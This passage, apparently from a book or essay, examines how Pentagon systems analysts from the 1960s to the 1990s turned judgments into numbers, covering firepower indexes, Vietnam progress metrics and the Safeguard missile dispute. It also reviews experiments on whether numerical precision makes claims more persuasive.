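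Enthoven gave this account about twenty years later, in round numbers. He wanted NATO to strengthen its conventional forces, which would have been pointless if it were hopelessly outmatched, so a finding of rough parity supported his policy. But anyone who accepts the size of the two armies can repeat the arithmetic. An opponent could still argue that the figures understated the Soviet army's strength, but he would have to explain why.

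People kept using the military's old figure of 175 anyway, although it arguably had more authority than it deserved. When American Heritage asked Enthoven why his findings had been lost, he said that the military was used to counting units and that many people thought it safest to overestimate an enemy. Others, he said, liked high estimates because they helped to justify larger forces, or suspected that anyone who offered lower ones wanted to disarm America. Enthoven thought the exaggeration did harm, because governments that believed they were hopelessly outnumbered saw little reason to improve their armies.

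The services' own studies could leave out even larger things. In 1961 the Navy gave McNamara its calculation of how many Polaris submarines the country needed, based on the list of targets. Enthoven remembered that the presentation never mentioned the Air Force, which had most of the strategic nuclear weapons at the time.

### Body counts and hamlet ratings

Officials in Washington wanted to know whether the United States was winning the Vietnam War. Travis (1990), in *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*, writes that the American effort from 1965 to 1967 centred on attrition and pacification. Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and pacification meant bringing the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. Policy-makers and key generals created the systems that reported progress on both.

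The main input for estimates of attrition was the body count. Soldiers counted the dead after a battle, often in a hurry and knowing that their superiors wanted a high figure. They had to decide whether a dead man without a uniform had been a guerrilla or a farmer. The count reached Washington as part of a total, and nobody there could tell how the soldiers had decided.

The other input was the enemy's strength. In 1967 the Central Intelligence Agency and the American command in Saigon disagreed about whether to include part-time village militia, which would have added more than 100,000 people. Suppose the enemy has 300,000 regular soldiers and 100,000 militia, and in one year loses 60,000 of the regulars and 20,000 of the militia. It has lost 20 per cent of each. But if the command leaves the militia out of the enemy's strength and still includes them in the body count, the loss appears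 to be

80,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 27 per cent.

Even if every death in that calculation was real, the war would still appear to be going a third better than it was.

The command measured pacification with the Hamlet Evaluation System. Each month American district advisers graded hamlets from A to E on matters such as security, local government and economic development. An adviser might have to grade dozens of hamlets, some of which he could rarely visit. Combining his grades into one overall grade also required deciding how much each matter counted. A hamlet with a new school and clinic, where guerrillas collected taxes at night, could look fairly good or very bad depending on the weight given to security. Even a perfect record of safety would not have shown whether the villagers supported the government or just lived near its soldiers.

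The advisers and infantrymen knew how rough their figures were, but the officials who read the totals saw little sign of it. This case fits the charge of entering guesses as data more closely than the other three do.

### The Systems Analysis office and the war

Critics have often blamed McNamara's analysts for these measures. Enthoven and Smith answered that their office had little part in running the war. According to Barrett, they said its essentially technical role kept it out of the major decisions and that the Joint Chiefs dismissed the informal studies Enthoven offered. They also wrote that nobody "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war".

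Those studies criticized the measures. One found that even if the inflated body counts were accurate, the enemy had enough manpower to fight on for years. Like the recount of Soviet divisions, it accepted the official number and showed that the number did not support the conclusion drawn from it. Another found that bombing had strained North Vietnam less than Washington expected, because it could replace what it lost. But as Barrett points out, this information came after the government had committed itself to the policy.

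Some of the evidence for the office's limited role is older than the book. In December 1968, while still in the Pentagon, Enthoven said that analysts' methods should extend to military operations, where they were used little or not at all. He was proposing this for the future, in an interview where he generally defended his record, so he had less reason to make excuses. He later told American Heritage that General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, did not think he needed hard scientific analysis of which operations worked. Travis's account of who created the reporting systems is also consistent with a limited role, though his "policy-makers" could include McNamara.

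The office did, however, analyse the fighting month by month in its *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. The Defense Department (1975) reprinted all fifty issues in twelve volumes, which run to 2,793 pages. They cover casualties, air operations, troop deployments, the security of the population and the cost of the war. The Hamlet Evaluation System is among the listed subjects, so the analysts were working with ratings that advisers had produced under those conditions.

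Enthoven also helped decide how many bombs commanders would get for Vietnam, though not how they would use them. He recalled flying to Hawaii about once a month in 1966 with Paul Ignatius, another assistant secretary, to review bomb production. Some people claimed that a shortage was coming, and Enthoven went to make sure someone examined the stated needs carefully.

He also advised McNamara on how many troops to send. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, contain a memorandum from May 1967 in which he argued against Westmoreland's request for about 200,000 more. On the most optimistic assumptions, he calculated, the extra troops would raise the enemy's losses to about 400 a week more than it could sustain. At that rate, wearing the enemy down would take ten years:

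400 × 52 × 10 = 208,000.

Johnson eventually approved far fewer troops than Westmoreland wanted, though the memorandum does not prove that Enthoven changed Johnson's mind. The memorandum is better evidence of the office's scepticism than a book from 1971, by which time many officials wanted to distance themselves from the war.

Enthoven and Smith's explanation for the failure in Vietnam resembles what they said about the TFX. Barrett reports that they admitted the aircraft had not been a success, but thought this was because McNamara had not followed his own precepts closely enough. In 1968 Enthoven likewise said that the Pentagon's unsatisfactory experiences had usually come from "not enough analysis rather than too much". He may have been right each time, but a defender can say this after any failure. To test the claim, one would need to know how comparable decisions turned out when officials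 did follow the analysts' advice.

The documents on Vietnam support a narrower claim than the one in Enthoven and Smith's book. The office had little influence over how commanders fought or what they chose to count, but more over how many troops and bombs they received. Barrett found no satisfactory explanation in the book for why McNamara, who had persistently questioned the services' figures on bombers and divisions, had not applied his own techniques to the largest military effort he undertook.

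## Audits of defence models and the 1971 inquiry into analysts' conduct

Many inputs to defence models were much harder to trace than hamlet ratings, which an analyst could in principle have checked with the district adviser who gave them. In 1972 Martin Shubik and Garry Brewer of RAND counted about 450 active military models, simulations and games in official catalogues, and modellers often used the output of one as input to another. In *Models, Data, and War*, a RAND report for the Air Force, Stockfisch (1975) traced one kind of input, the firepower score, to its origin.

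### From a goat to a force ratio

A firepower score states how much one weapon is worth compared with another. Planners want such scores because armies mix riflemen, tanks and artillery, and nobody can add these up without a common unit. In the US Army's 1973 manual for training exercises, a rifle at 300 metres scored 1, a machine gun 6, an 81-millimetre mortar 12 and a tank 32. Umpires added the scores on each side and divided one total by the other. In one case the attackers had 3,180 points and the defenders 1,040:

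3,180 ÷ 1,040 ≈ 3.1.

The umpire let a mechanised attacker advance across open country at 1,100 metres an hour when the ratio was 3 to 1, and at 3,300 metres an hour when it was 5 to 1.

The manual's scores came mostly from officers' experience and were hard to mistake for measurements. It made a mortar worth 12 rifles and a machine gun worth 6. The designers of TACSPIEL, an Army war game of 1963, had also relied on experienced officers, but they made a mortar worth 40 rifles and a machine gun worth 3. Under the manual, umpires were to adjust the results to the circumstances.

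In the mid-1960s the Army's Combat Developments Command introduced a new firepower index that drew on laboratory research. For artillery, it multiplied the "lethal area" of each type of shell by the number of such shells a gun was expected to fire in a day. Stockfisch illustrated this with hypothetical figures for a howitzer that fires three types of shell:

(120 × 20) + (200 × 10) + (300 × 5) = 5,900.

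A battalion of 18 howitzers then scores 106,200. That looks much more like a measurement than the manual's 12 points for a mortar.

The lethal area is not a patch of ground on which everyone dies. Suppose a shell bursts and a standing man has at least an 80 per cent chance of becoming a casualty within the nearest 50 square metres, 50 per cent in the next 200, and 10 per cent in the 400 beyond that. The lethal area is

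(50 × 0.8) + (200 × 0.5) + (400 × 0.1) = 180 square metres.

Laboratories could measure some of the factors behind those percentages by exploding a shell and recording the size, speed and spread of its fragments. They also needed to know how a fragment would injure a man.

Army researchers in the 1950s shot Angora goats to estimate how far fragment wounds would disable a soldier. They used goats because chimpanzees cost too much. The published analysis used fragments of three sizes, each at three speeds. After an autopsy, a medical assessor examined the path of each wound and estimated how far a similar wound would disable a soldier, in steps of 25 per cent. He made separate estimates for different tasks, such as taking part in an assault half a minute after being hit or carrying supplies half a day later. Two people shared the assessments, which were then adjusted to agree. Stockfisch found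 the record obscure but thought the estimates for humans seemed to rest on one surgeon's opinion.

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories then fitted a curve to the nine points, so that designers could predict the effect of fragments nobody had fired:

P = 1 − exp[−a(mvᵝ − b)ⁿ].

Here P is the probability that a random hit incapacitates a man, m is the fragment's weight and v its speed. The exponent β determines how much speed matters. Some researchers thought it should be near 2 because they believed kinetic energy did the damage, and others argued for 3. Doubling a fragment's speed multiplies the term mvᵝ by four if β is 2 and by eight if it is 3. The laboratory chose β by drawing a curve through the points by eye. It set b at roughly the energy needed to break the skin and calculated a and n by least squares, a standard method of fitting a curve to data. Stockfisch could not see how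 anyone would work out the margin of error, or what it would mean.

He did not blame the laboratories. They had wanted to know whether a shell should break into fragments of around 100 grains (6.5 grams) or much smaller ones, and a rough curve may well have been good enough for that. The people who later built the firepower index used the curve for a different purpose, which changed what the number meant. If four soldiers are hit and each has a score of 25 per cent, the surgeon's method treats all four as a quarter disabled. A combat model might instead remove one man and leave three unhurt, which could matter a good deal in a simulated firefight.

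The other half of the index, the number of shells fired per day, drew on past wars, but firing rates in those wars had depended on shipping space, trucks and budgets. General Maxwell Taylor said at the end of the Korean War that he could not judge whether his side should have fired a tenth as much ammunition or ten times as much. One Army study added the rate of "harassment and interdiction" fire from Vietnam, which by one working definition was the shooting gunners did when they had shells and nothing else to do. The calculation could also be circular. Planners used firepower indexes to set the strength of each side in a war game, played the game to find out how many shells the Army needed, and could then put that number into the index. If the planned rate of fire doubled, so did the battalion's score, even with the same guns and men.

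Campaign models such as ATLAS then used the index, calculating casualties and the movement of the front from the ratio between the two sides. A reader would have had to trace these results back through the index, the lethal area, the curve and the autopsy to reach the surgeon. Stockfisch thought the experiments behind the index may have made it seem more objective than the manual's scores, although both depended on judgment.

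Enthoven and Smith were two of the most careful analysts in the Pentagon, but in their book on the McNamara years they used firepower scores just after warning readers about them. They wrote that the weights in the scores were "largely arbitrary, with little basis in theory or combat experience". In the next sentence, as Stockfisch noticed, they reported that the scores still showed an American division to have much more firepower than a Soviet one, and over the following pages they referred to "combat power". Their comparison of the two armies' manpower did not need the scores, so the lapse does little harm to their main argument.

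Tracing a number to a weak source does not prove that it led to a bad decision. If both sides have only artillery, an error that inflates its value by the same factor for each does not change the ratio between them. The error matters when planners compare artillery with infantry or aircraft, which is what the index was for. Stockfisch thought that better ballistics would not solve this problem, because nobody knew enough about war to say how much each branch should count. A later index relied openly on judgment for some of its weights, taking them from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates in rounds and revise them after seeing one another's answers.

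The Air Force, which competed with the Army for money, paid for Stockfisch's report criticising the Army's index. However, Stockfisch sent a draft to the Army's senior official for operations research and to the chief analyst at the Ballistic Research Laboratories, and overhauled it in response to their comments. He also named the technical reports behind each step, so the Army could have pointed out any errors.

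### The congressional auditors and the base of sand

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, asked whether such problems were widespread. GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980) drew on more than 900 technical reports and articles and on interviews with officials, officers and contractors. The Pentagon estimated that it spent about $250 million a year on quantitative studies. GAO had no doubt that these studies had helped with decisions, but it called scientific understanding of what conventional forces could do "relatively primitive".

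The auditors borrowed the word "squishy" from Ralph Strauch of RAND for problems that have no well-defined mathematical form. The question of how many troops NATO needs is squishy because the answer depends on things like how stubbornly soldiers will fight. Two analysts with the same facts can write different, equally plausible equations and reach opposite conclusions, and neither can refute the other.

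The equations for losses in battle show how much can depend on this choice. GAO compared two of them, using a fight between 20 NATO tanks and 60 Warsaw Pact tanks. Under the "square law", named after the engineer F. W. Lanchester, a side's strength is the quality of each tank multiplied by the square of the number of tanks. To match the larger force, each NATO tank would have to be

60² ÷ 20² = 9

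times as good as its opponent. Under the "linear law", strength rises only in proportion to numbers, so a tank three times as good would be enough. A general who wants to know whether to buy a few excellent tanks or many ordinary ones will get very different advice from the two laws. Stockfisch found no clear evidence from actual battles for the square law, and suspected that it might be impossible to test.

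GAO wanted every study's report to state the study's assumptions and limits. It recommended that Congress ask what each study assumed or who had made its judgments, and how far anyone had appraised the model. The Pentagon replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory. GAO's later *DOD Simulations* similarly recommended that the Secretary of Defense explore requiring a statement about validation with every simulation's results. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as not implemented.

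*The Base of Sand Problem*, a white paper by Davis and Blumenthal that RAND published in 1991, was harsher still. It called the Pentagon's approach to developing and using combat models "fatally flawed" and said that many models lacked a solid foundation. Davis and Blumenthal, both specialists, judged the field as a whole, whereas Stockfisch had traced a single input. They said they had reached their conclusion separately before they began to write together. It also fits Shubik and Brewer's 1972 finding that basic research was lacking. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, modellers relied instead on official doctrine, the views of experts and historians, the physical sciences, or their own best guesses.

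The agreement between these critics is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the four were not independent of each other. Stockfisch thanked Brewer and Strauch for comments on his draft, and GAO took much of its argument from Strauch and most of its title from Stockfisch. RAND employed several of the critics and published all the reports except GAO's. The critics were still probably right that data were lacking, since the Pentagon did not respond by producing any.

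### How many Minuteman missiles would survive

White (1971), in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making*, raised the worry that studies could be misused with a group of analysts in a civilian agency. They told him that other analysts would object if somebody misused a study, and that this professional criticism would usually be enough to control misuse. A public dispute about missile defence had just tested this idea.

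In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system to protect the silos of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The case for it depended partly on how many Minutemen would survive a Soviet attack without it. George Rathjens, a professor at MIT who opposed Safeguard, told the Senate that about a quarter would survive even if the Soviet Union built up its large SS-9 missiles as fast as the Pentagon feared. Albert Wohlstetter, a former RAND strategist who supported Safeguard, put the figure at about 5 per cent.

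Three assumptions contributed most to the difference between Rathjens's and Wohlstetter's calculations. Rathjens assumed that the silos were more resistant to blast than Wohlstetter thought the official data allowed. Rathjens also assumed that each SS-9 carried four one-megaton warheads, while Wohlstetter assumed three five-megaton warheads. Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviet Union could see which of its missiles had failed at launch and send others to the same targets.

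A simplified calculation, using probabilities invented for illustration, shows how these assumptions can turn a quarter into a twentieth. In it, the Soviet Union fires 500 missiles. Eighty per cent launch properly and 95 per cent of those work afterwards, so a warhead arrives 76 per cent of the time. A one-megaton warhead that arrives destroys a strong silo two times in three and a weaker silo four times in five. A five-megaton warhead that arrives destroys the weaker silo 99 times in 100.

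With four small warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two at each silo. A strong silo survives both with a probability of

(1 − 0.76 × 0.667)² ≈ 0.24.

The other cases follow in the same way, with the attacker spreading his warheads as evenly as possible.

| Warheads on each missile | Silos | Failed launches replaced? | Minutemen surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 1 megaton | Strong | No | 243 |
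| Four of 1 megaton | Weaker | No | 154 |
| Three of 5 megatons | Weaker | No | 154 |
| Four of 1 megaton | Weaker | Yes | 131 |
| Three of 5 megatons | Weaker | Yes | 48 |

Once the silos are weaker, switching to bigger warheads makes no difference by itself, because the attacker then has fewer warheads and half the silos get only one. Replacing failed launches alone makes a modest difference, but the two changes together remove more than two-thirds of the survivors. An analyst who tested his result by changing one assumption at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

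Of the three assumptions, only the strength of a silo was an engineering estimate, so someone with access to the data could check Rathjens's figure. The other two, about warheads and the replacement of failed launches, were forecasts of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in the middle or late 1970s. Rathjens could not prove that it would choose small warheads, nor could Wohlstetter prove that it would manage to re-aim missiles during an attack.

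The decision to build Safeguard depended on more than how many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack. Rathjens thought a quarter of the force would be more than enough for retaliation, and the Navy's Polaris submarines carried another 656 missiles. Many opponents also doubted that Safeguard would work, since an attacker could aim at its radars. A senator could accept either Wohlstetter's estimate that 5 per cent would survive or Rathjens's estimate of a quarter, and still vote for or against the system. The Senate split evenly in August 1969, and Vice President Agnew's vote saved the programme.

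### The society sits in judgment

Wohlstetter then asked the Operations Research Society of America, the analysts' professional body, to examine the participants' conduct. The society appointed a committee, which reported in 1971 and largely sided with Wohlstetter on the disputed calculations. It found that Rathjens and other prominent opponents of Safeguard had made errors and presented some of their analysis misleadingly. With these findings, the society published guidelines for the practice of operations research, asking analysts to state their assumptions and be open about the limits of their work.

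The committee did not judge whether the country should build Safeguard. This was a sensible limit, since the society had no special authority on that question, but it also helped one side. Wohlstetter had chosen the subject of his complaint from the part of the debate where his opponents were weakest. The committee did not give the same scrutiny to the government's claims that Safeguard would work, although an error there could have mattered more to the Senate than an error about the strength of silos.

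Rathjens and his colleagues refused to take part in the inquiry, and some of the society's own members objected to it. Some thought a professional society should not act as a court in a political dispute. Others complained that it had examined only one side's calculations and given the public the impression that the case against Safeguard had collapsed. The timing was also a problem, because the society published its rules in the same report that condemned people for their conduct two years earlier.

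Defenders of the inquiry reasonably replied that senators had heard two experts give figures that differed by a factor of five, and that few senators could have worked out why. If analysts would not say which assumptions were mistakes and which were forecasts, it is hard to see who else could. The committee's work on the calculations was therefore useful, but the committee could have published the same findings without judging anyone's professional conduct.

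In 1973, after the quarrel had ended, GAO printed "Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research" as an appendix to its review of the Pentagon's computer war games for the House Appropriations Committee. GAO also concluded that many of the models needed improvement.

### Analysis as a craft

The committee could check Rathjens's figure for a silo, but it could not verify a forecast of Soviet missiles. Giandomenico Majone, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, tried to describe good work in cases where nobody can verify the answer. In *The Craft of Applied Systems Analysis*, Majone (1980) argued that asking whether systems analysis is scientific is unproductive. The wartime pioneers of operations research had been natural scientists, and the standards of natural science suited them because military operations repeated themselves. They could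 test whether a new search pattern found more submarines by counting those found the following month, whereas RAND's strategists had no nuclear war to supply such data.

In *Scientific and Social Aspects of Systems Analysis*, Majone (1976) proposed judging an analysis, including the analyst's data, information and tools, as one judges skilled work. A cabinetmaker cannot prove that a chair is correct, but other cabinetmakers can tell whether he chose sound wood and made good joints.

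Data are never perfect, so analysts must judge whether they are good enough for their purpose. Nine sets of observations on goats might be adequate for designing a shell but not for comparing two armies. Turning data into information, for example by fitting a curve, requires three further judgments: that the summary is worth the loss of detail, that the curve fits, and that it is the right one among the many that could fit. The laboratory's formula involved all three, and Stockfisch mentioned another formula, borrowed from the study of mechanical failures, that would have implied a different idea of what makes a wound disabling. Majone warned that analysts who want to look scientific often choose mathematical tools they do not understand well enough to know when they apply.

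He also thought an analysis was partly an argument. An analyst describes the world, recommends an action and tries to persuade somebody, and each of these tasks should be judged by a different standard. Rathjens's estimate of a quarter was a description, while his claim that a quarter was enough was closer to a recommendation, so refuting the estimate does not refute the claim.

This approach does not require exact numbers. Majone (1981), in *The Genesis of Applied Systems Analysis*, quotes the physicist Patrick Blackett, who led some of Britain's wartime operations research. Blackett told new recruits not to leave a promising problem alone because they lacked exact data, since rough figures often supported a useful conclusion. He also told them to avoid "undue and unnecessary precision". By that standard, a surgeon's guess is a respectable input, but passing it on without saying that it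 is a guess is poor workmanship.

Majone's proposal is difficult to apply because only people who practise the craft can judge it. He wrote that analysts' criteria were mostly informal and tacit, and he wanted them made explicit so that people could argue about them. He also thought that good standards depended on professional organisations to uphold them. The American society had tried to do this in 1971, and the attempt split its members. A decade later Majone still described the field's quality control as fragile, and thought that new methods survived more through academic fashion and outside support than through sober assessment.

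### Whether only explicit models can be audited

These audits give some support to defenders of systems analysis. Stockfisch could trace a firepower index back to a goat because analysts had written down each step. No one could have done this for a general's feeling that artillery was worth more than infantry. Similarly, Wohlstetter could find the source of his disagreement with Rathjens because both men had used numbers. He could not have found it if Rathjens had said only that "enough" missiles would survive.

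This is a strong point, but it applies to any recorded judgment, whether or not it goes into a model. TACSPIEL's designers recorded that a mortar was worth 40 rifles and gave their reasons, including the casualties bullets and mortars had caused in the Second World War. Another officer could dispute the figure in five minutes. The laboratory-based index was documented more fully but was much harder to dispute, because a critic first had to understand ballistics, wound surgery and curve fitting. Many of the reports Stockfisch cited were also classified, so most outsiders could not have repeated his search.

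A model with poor data can also be useful, provided people know its purpose. *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* describes legitimate uses for models that conflict with some of the data or are grossly implausible in some respect, and recommends that analysts be clear about a model's actual purpose. The table of surviving Minutemen is a very bad model of a nuclear war, but it shows why two of the assumptions have to be tested together.

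The defenders' point also concerns what an auditor could do, but audits were rare. The new firepower index had been in use for most of a decade when Stockfisch published his report. He suggested questions that anyone could ask about a number without an audit, such as whether it came from a measurement or a model, whether anyone had tested the model, and, if it rested on individuals' judgment, who they were and where they worked. An officer who asked these questions about the lethal area of a howitzer shell might have quickly learned that it depended on data from goats, but a figure of 106,200 gave him little reason to ask.

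## Experiments on whether numbers make claims more believable

If a figure like 106,200 discourages an officer from asking where it came from, that must be partly because of how he reads numbers. Psychologists and political scientists can test this by giving people the same claim with and without numbers. If numbers give a judgment authority it would otherwise lack, people should trust the numerical version more or be more willing to act on it.

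### A hostage rescue in words and in percentages

The closest test used people much like the officers who attended RAND's course. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) presented hypothetical decisions to 208 students at the National War College, three-quarters of them military officers, and to 1,458 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One case concerned a proposed rescue of three American aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the suspected compound and that, if they were, soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The others read 65 per cent and 80 per cent instead. Two more cases concerned a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Participants rated their support for acting, and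 for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only the hostage case.

Support for acting did not rise when the odds were given in numbers. At Air University it fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the online participants, support for acting fell by 0.45 across the three cases. The War College students also became more cautious about the hostage rescue when its odds were middling, but across all their cases support fell by only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so numbers are unlikely to have raised these officials' support by more than about a fifth of a point.

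Friedman and colleagues also tested whether numbers make good odds look better and bad odds look worse. They wrote optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions of each case and found that numbers did not raise support even in the optimistic ones. They concluded that numerical probabilities do not create an illusion of rigour that pushes people into action.

This conclusion applies less directly to the charge against systems analysis than it may seem to, because readers of both versions of the hostage case learned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. The experiment therefore compared openly labelled judgments in words and in numbers, whereas the critics complained about judgments without labels. It suggests that numbers do little harm when the analyst says they are judgments, but it did not test the case of a general who receives only the line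 "aircraft 160, missiles 120".

The words may also have conveyed better odds than the numbers did. The raid carried a 35 per cent risk of hurting civilians, which the verbal version called "unlikely". Elsewhere in their paper, Friedman and colleagues use an earlier survey of how people interpret such words. It put "unlikely" at 16 per cent, "likely" at 69 and "very likely" at 85. On those readings, the chance of finding the hostages and bringing them home is

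words: 0.69 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59

numbers: 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52.

Someone who read the numbers so had good reason to be more cautious, even if the numerical form itself had no effect on them. But the verbal version included a scale showing all seven phrases in order, which may have narrowed the gap.

Words can disguise a judgment too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs agreed that the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the report's author expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Several verbal forecasts together may mislead even more. Strueder and Windschitl, in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, describe research by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people reached an extreme judgment more often when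 they combined two verbal forecasts than when they combined two numerical ones. If two advisers each say an event is "rather likely", their listener may decide that it is very likely, but if both say 65 per cent, the listener will probably stay near 65.

### Asking people for numbers

Friedman and colleagues also studied the people who produce estimates. They asked the War College students, and 1,561 other online participants, to judge the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues converted both kinds of answer to a common scale and measured accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. War College students who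 used numbers scored 14 per cent worse than those who used words, and online participants who used numbers scored 11 per cent worse.

Overconfidence explains the difference. The officials' numerical estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 per cent, compared with 19 points for the verbal ones. To see why that is costly, consider someone who is right four times out of five. If she says 80 per cent every time, her average score is

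0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

If she says 95 per cent, it is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18.

Her knowledge is the same in both cases, but her score is about 14 per cent worse because she overstated it.

The size of the gap depends on how one interprets the phrases. For the officials, it fell to between 6 and 8 per cent when Friedman and colleagues used other interpretations, and among the more accurate half of them it was too small to distinguish from chance. Training may reduce it further. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

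This experiment is relevant to the claim that analysts entered guesses as data. An analyst who asks a specialist for the loss rate of a future aircraft may get a more extreme answer than the specialist's knowledge justifies, so the number can be misleading even before it impresses a reader. But a specialist who says "95 per cent" and turns out to be wrong cannot easily explain the error away by arguing about what he meant, as he could if he had said "very likely".

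### An equation that meant nothing

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) found that readers rated research more highly when its abstract included a meaningless equation. The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk and asked them to rate the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

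Readers rated the abstract with the equation an average of 4.7 points higher than the one without it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The advantage depended on what the readers had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Extra points for the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

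The overall effect was fairly small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Experience of reading research did not reduce it, since people who had read more than 100 reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training made the difference. The added sentence also told readers that the researchers had built a model, so some readers may have been giving credit for extra work. A version with an equally irrelevant sentence in plain English would have separated the effect of the equation from the effect of apparent extra work.

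Eriksson's experiment is closer to the critics' complaint than the hostage case is, because the readers had no warning and many could not check the equation. The Army laboratory's formula for the effect of shell fragments would have put a general without mathematical training in much the same position. A percentage is easier to question than Eriksson's equation, which readers could judge only by how learned it looked. Anyone who reads that the hostages are 65 per cent likely to be in the compound can work out that there is a 35 per cent chance of raiding the wrong place.

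Participants in the two experiments also had different tasks. Eriksson's participants judged the quality of research, and nothing depended on their answer. Participants in the hostage case had to imagine sending soldiers who might die. A person can think highly of a study and still refuse to act on it, as some readers of a RAND report may have done, so higher quality ratings alone do not show that equations change decisions.

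Expertise seems to matter more in some tasks than in others. Officials and online participants both became more cautious about the hostage rescue when they read numbers, although the officials were much better at estimating probabilities. But in Eriksson's experiment, only readers from outside science and technology clearly preferred the equation. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) report in *The too-much precision effect* that very precise "anchors", the opening figures that pull later estimates towards them, can backfire with people who know the subject.

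### Precision as a sign of confidence

The precision of a number can also influence people. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments published in 2014, which InvestmentNews described in *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In the first, participants saw other people's answers to factual questions and judged someone who answered "2,611 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 people guessed the prices of objects after hearing suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63. When they then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given more precise figures.

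Preferring a precise adviser is often sensible, because people who know a distance to the mile usually give it to the mile. The preference misleads when an adviser's precision doesn't match their knowledge. In 1948, analysts reportedly valued a nuclear submarine at 1.41 conventional ones. They might have seemed less sure of themselves if they had written "somewhere between one and two", even though their knowledge would have been the same.

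Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precision stops influencing people when they have reason to doubt a speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. If this holds in government, a decimal place would have the most effect on officials who already trusted the analysts, and very little on an admiral who thought they wanted to cancel his ship. This difference in trust would also explain how members of Congress could ridicule cost-effectiveness studies that McNamara found persuasive.

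Numbers may affect how people approach a problem as well as whom they believe. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports three experiments with 3,193 participants. It found that people are tempted to calculate when a problem contains numbers, even when the right answer needs no mathematics. Adding more numbers led to more needless calculation and fewer correct answers. Someone given one figure for a submarine's worth and another for its cost may likewise divide the first by the second without asking whether the worth of submarines can be added up.

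### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

An analyst might leave out uncertainty for fear of not being believed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether that fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, each participant read a figure from an official report, such as 1,484,000 for British unemployment. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment), and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

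On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people who had produced the number barely changed with a range but fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the sentence. Van der Bles and colleagues then changed a live BBC News article about unemployment and questioned 1,531 of its readers. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the reported rate of 3.9 per cent had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

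These averages may hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier American studies of environmental health risks. In those studies, 25 to 49 per cent of participants thought a range made the government seem honest and competent, while 8 to 20 per cent thought it made the government seem dishonest or incompetent.

Pentagon studies mostly dealt with forecasts, which people might treat differently from current statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first repeated the test on 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a current figure, the share of older Covid patients who needed hospital care. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and stating the uncertainty in a sentence lowered it by 0.26. They then gave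 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily Covid deaths or a prediction for the following week. A range did not significantly reduce trust in either. They mention a contrary result from another study, in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths said they trusted scientists less than people who saw one number did.

On balance, an analyst can give a range without losing much credibility, but readers may take little notice of it. The forecast in the British study was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. People who saw that range, whose top is nearly three times its bottom, rated the forecast as no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone. In an earlier experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, doubling the width of a range made little difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers also thought "an estimated 116,000" was just as certain as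 "116,000", so an analyst who calls his guess an estimate probably does little to show readers that it is uncertain.

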